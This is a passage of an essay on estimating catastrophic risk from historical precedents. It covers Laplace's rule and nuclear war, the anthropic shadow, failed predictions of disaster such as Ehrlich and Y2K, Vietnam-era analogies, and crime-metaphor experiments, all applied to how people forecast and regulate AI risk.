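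Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) collects several more estimates. The table includes two of them, one from a study of false alarms by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler and one from "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

| Basis of the estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 81 years without nuclear war | Any nuclear war | 1.2% |
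| One nuclear war in 82 years | Any nuclear war | 2.4% |
| Crises like Cuba | Full-scale war between the US and Russia | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| False alarms | Accidental war between the US and Russia | 0.9% (90% range: 0.02% to 7%) |
| Superforecasters in 2018 | Nuclear attack by a state that kills anyone | 0.4% |

The estimates differ partly because they describe different events, but the choice of reference class matters even for similar events. The chance of at least one attack in 50 years would be 18 per cent if the yearly chance stayed at 0.4 per cent, and 70 per cent if it stayed at 2.4 per cent.

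Near misses seem to offer more information, but Laplace's rule cannot extract it. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents over 72 years, one of which is the actual use of the bomb in 1945. If the other 59 are trials that ended without nuclear war, each new incident has a 1/61 chance of leading to one. At 59 incidents in 72 years, that is 1.3 per cent a year, almost the same as counting quiet years. The number of incidents hardly matters, because it cancels out of the calculation:

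n/T × 1/(n + 2) ≈ 1/T

Here n is the number of incidents and T is the number of years. Near misses are informative only when historians can judge how close each one came, and they disagree about that. Baum and colleagues therefore give no probability. Rethink Priorities points out that many false alarms ended when officers noticed that no other instrument showed an attack. This may mean that the checks work well, or that the world was repeatedly lucky.

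The rule has another weakness, which Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, set out to fix. The answer can depend on the unit of time. If the 81 quiet years are a single trial, the chance of nuclear war in the next 81 years is one in three. If they are 81 separate trials, it is almost one in two. Their formula for the chance that nothing happens in the next t years, after T years without the event, gives the same answer in any unit:

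1/(1 + t/T)

For the next 81 years, this version of Laplace's rule gives a probability of exactly one half. Its proponents warn that it works badly when the record is short and there are reasons to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that the original rule tends to exaggerate the risk of unprecedented events because, before the first trial, it gives them an even chance of happening.

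Human extinction caused by AI is an extreme case. It has never happened, so an estimate based on the record reflects little more than the date from which a forecaster starts counting. Counting from 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI, gives a chance of 1/72, or 1.4 per cent, for the next year. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives about 1/6, or 17 per cent, and counting every year since humans evolved gives about one in 300,000.

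Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) object to such probability estimates altogether in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 papers on AI and existential risk. They argue that a probability makes a guess look objective and its author look like an expert. One paper in their sample estimated that a certain kind of AI system could cut the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil also found that almost none of the papers considered the practical conditions for AI development, such as investment and access to chips.

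A precise probability can hide a guess, but a forecaster who writes "plausible" instead of 5 per cent is still guessing, and the guess is harder to check. With a number, critics can at least ask which past cases it came from and how it changes with a different set.

### What survivors can observe

All these estimates rely on historical records, and people can only observe a history in which they did not go extinct. Baum and colleagues give this as a reason to think that the record understates the risk of nuclear war. They cite a 2010 paper by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who called the effect an "anthropic shadow".

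If 1,000 planets each faced a 1 per cent chance of extinction a year, and another 1,000 faced a 0.01 per cent chance, about 443 of the first group and 992 of the second would still have inhabitants after 81 years. Historians on all 1,435 would report 81 years without extinction.

Philosophers disagree about what those historians should conclude. Some say the historians learn nothing from having survived, because they could not have observed anything else. Others reply that 69 per cent of the inhabited planets are safe, so survival is some evidence of safety. Teruji Thomas defended a version of the second view in 2024. An example from the philosopher John Leslie supports it. A prisoner who survives a volley from fifty marksmen could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

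The second view seems more convincing, but even if it is right, the years since 1945 are only weak evidence that our planet is the safe kind. A historian who first thought both kinds of planet equally likely would now favour the safe kind by only about two to one.

The distortion is smaller for disasters that leave survivors. Suppose there had been an even chance of a large nuclear war by now, and that such a war would have left 3 billion of the world's 8 billion people alive. Of the 11 billion people alive across the two possible histories, 3 billion, or 27 per cent, would remember a war. People who estimated the risk from memory would therefore tend to put it too low.

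Longer records help with forecasting. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000-year history of *Homo sapiens* to estimate the chance of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that it was almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year, and that plausible selection effects would not change the result much. This limit applies to dangers people have faced throughout that time, such as asteroids and volcanoes, but not to newer ones such as nuclear weapons or AI.

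### Predictions of disaster that failed

Sceptics about AI risk often draw their precedents from past predictions of disaster rather than from disasters themselves. One of their favourite examples is *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed a few million people in that decade. Since the book appeared, the world's population has more than doubled and the average diet has improved.

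People prevented the famine, which is the usual defence of Ehrlich's prediction. Plant breeders developed short, high-yielding wheat, and India's harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. But the prediction was still wrong, because Ehrlich said that no emergency programme could prevent the deaths. His book also deserves almost no credit for the breeding work, which began in Mexico in the 1940s, though earlier worries about hunger deserve some.

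False alarms can also do harm. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock recommended that the United States stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India. Fear of overpopulation helped justify India's sterilisation campaign of 1976–77, in which the authorities sterilised about 8 million people, many under pressure or by force.

The year-2000 bug is a better example of a danger that people removed. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent perhaps $300 billion or more on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The faults that remained show that the problem was real. In Sheffield, for example, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 received wrong Down's syndrome test results.

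Critics of Y2K spending point out that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less and suffered few failures. Comparing countries that prepared differently is a fair way to judge what the precautions were worth, but these countries also relied less on computers and benefited from software that foreign companies had already repaired. The preparations probably prevented many failures, though organisations may well have spent more than they needed to.

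Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without action. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues modelled a world that never restricted CFCs, the chemicals covered by the ozone treaty, and found that it would have lost about two-thirds of its ozone layer by 2065. So when a predicted disaster does not happen, that alone is little evidence that the prediction was foolish. Sceptics have to ask whether anyone acted on the warning and whether the action could have worked.

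Their reference class is also incomplete. It leaves out correct warnings, such as Yandell Henderson's in 1925 that lead poisoning would spread unnoticed. And a list of human extinction predictions can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to add a success. If a sceptic listed 50 failed extinction predictions, Laplace's rule would still give the next one a 1/52 chance of being right, or about 2 per cent. That is probably too high, for the reasons already given, but the list alone can't justify an estimate of zero.

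Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reject the argument that AI is safe because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, because they consider the past a poor guide to a technology improving so quickly. They compare waiting for proof to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. Their objection also weakens the case for alarm, since if the past is a poor guide to AI, the Spanish conquests are no more useful as a precedent than Ehrlich's mistake.

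### Korea, Munich and the decision to fight in Vietnam

Precedents can influence officials who never calculate a probability. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified records and interviews with former officials to study how American leaders used history when they decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He argued that analogies helped them define the situation, judge what was at stake and find a response. In his account, leaders also used analogies to judge whether each option would succeed, whether it was morally right and what dangers it carried.

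Three analogies mattered most:

| Precedent | What officials took from it |
|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | Giving way to an aggressor leads to a bigger war |
| Korea, 1950–1953 | American troops can save the south, but too much pressure on the north may bring China into the war |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | A Western army can lose to Vietnamese forces, as the French did |

In July 1965 President Johnson described five options to his advisers: bomb North Vietnam far more heavily, withdraw, carry on as before, call up the reserves and put the country on a war footing, or quietly send the troops his commanders wanted. He chose the last. The Munich analogy explains only why he would not withdraw. The Korean analogy also explains why he rejected the heavier bombing, because Chinese troops had entered the Korean War in 1950 when American forces approached China's border.

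Many scholars think politicians decide first and look for an analogy afterwards. Khong replied that officials used the Korean analogy in private meetings as well as in speeches, and that it fits the details of the policy they chose. This is good evidence that they believed the analogy, but weaker evidence that it caused the decision, since Johnson also had domestic reasons for a middle course. He feared that a defeat would ruin him politically, and that an openly declared war would take money and attention from his social programmes.

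George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, attacked the comparison between Vietnam and Korea in a long memorandum in October 1964. In Korea, he wrote, the United States had a United Nations mandate and a stable government to defend, and the enemy had sent an army across a border. In South Vietnam, the government kept changing and the enemy was largely an insurgency. Ball was applying something like the causal test for an analogy, decades before anyone proposed it for AI. His colleagues read his list of differences but continued to use the analogy.

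### Crime as a beast or a virus

Historians can't rerun the meetings of 1965 without the Korean War, but psychologists can run experiments that change a single comparison, though the decisions involved are much less important. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same statistics in both versions.

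Seventy-four per cent of the "beast" group suggested that the city use enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of the "virus" group. The others mostly suggested social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3 per cent of the students named the metaphor as an influence, and most pointed to the statistics. When the psychologists repeated the experiment online with a new report whose two versions differed by only one word, 71 per cent of the "beast" group suggested enforcement, compared with 54 per cent of the "virus" group.

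In further experiments, the difference disappeared when people merely thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading about crime, so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. The metaphor changed what people wanted to investigate when it came in the first sentence, but not when it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky inferred that an early metaphor affects how readers interpret everything that follows.

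Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, noticed that the original studies had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor had pushed people towards enforcement or the virus metaphor had pushed them away from it. They added a report that called crime a "problem", and in two of their four experiments they also asked people for their views before showing them any report. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used.

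Their first three experiments had about a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small one. They therefore made the fourth large enough to detect a small effect, but still did not find one. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that public opinion on crime had shifted and that researchers needed up-to-date measures of it. In their new experiments, the metaphors still had an effect.

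The studies suggest that a metaphor can sometimes change people's answers, but that the effect is fragile and probably smaller than it appeared in the first experiments. The participants also had no responsibility for Addison and only a few minutes to think. An official writing an AI law hears from companies, lawyers and voters, any of whom may offer a different comparison.

Few experiments have tested analogies for AI directly. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction changed how worried readers were, but they did not compare precedents. In a survey experiment that Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published in 2018, people who had seen more science fiction films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Among keen fans, the link was stronger when the researchers mentioned the films first. But people choose which films to watch, so the films may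 not have caused the opposition.

People's views on AI may be easier to influence than their views on crime, because many people have thought less about AI. An experiment could test this by describing the same AI system as similar to a nuclear weapon, a new medicine or electricity, with a neutral description as a control, and asking people which rules they want. The descriptions would have to avoid suggesting the answer, because someone who reads that AI is like a medicine and then asks for safety trials may only be completing the comparison.

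Some comparisons also leave out the feature of AI that matters most, which is that it could act on its own. Kluth recalls that Oppenheimer likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. That comparison favours deterrence. The strategist Thomas Schelling preferred two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol, where the main danger is an accident and the safer policy is to slow down. As Kluth points out, both comparisons assume that only people act, so neither accounts for an AI system as another player.

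There is even less evidence about AI policy. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a new Manhattan Project in a public report. Khong could compare what officials said in public with what they said in private because the government had released records of their meetings. Until historians have similar records for AI, they will not know whether the comparison with the Manhattan Project helped officials choose a policy or only justify it publicly.
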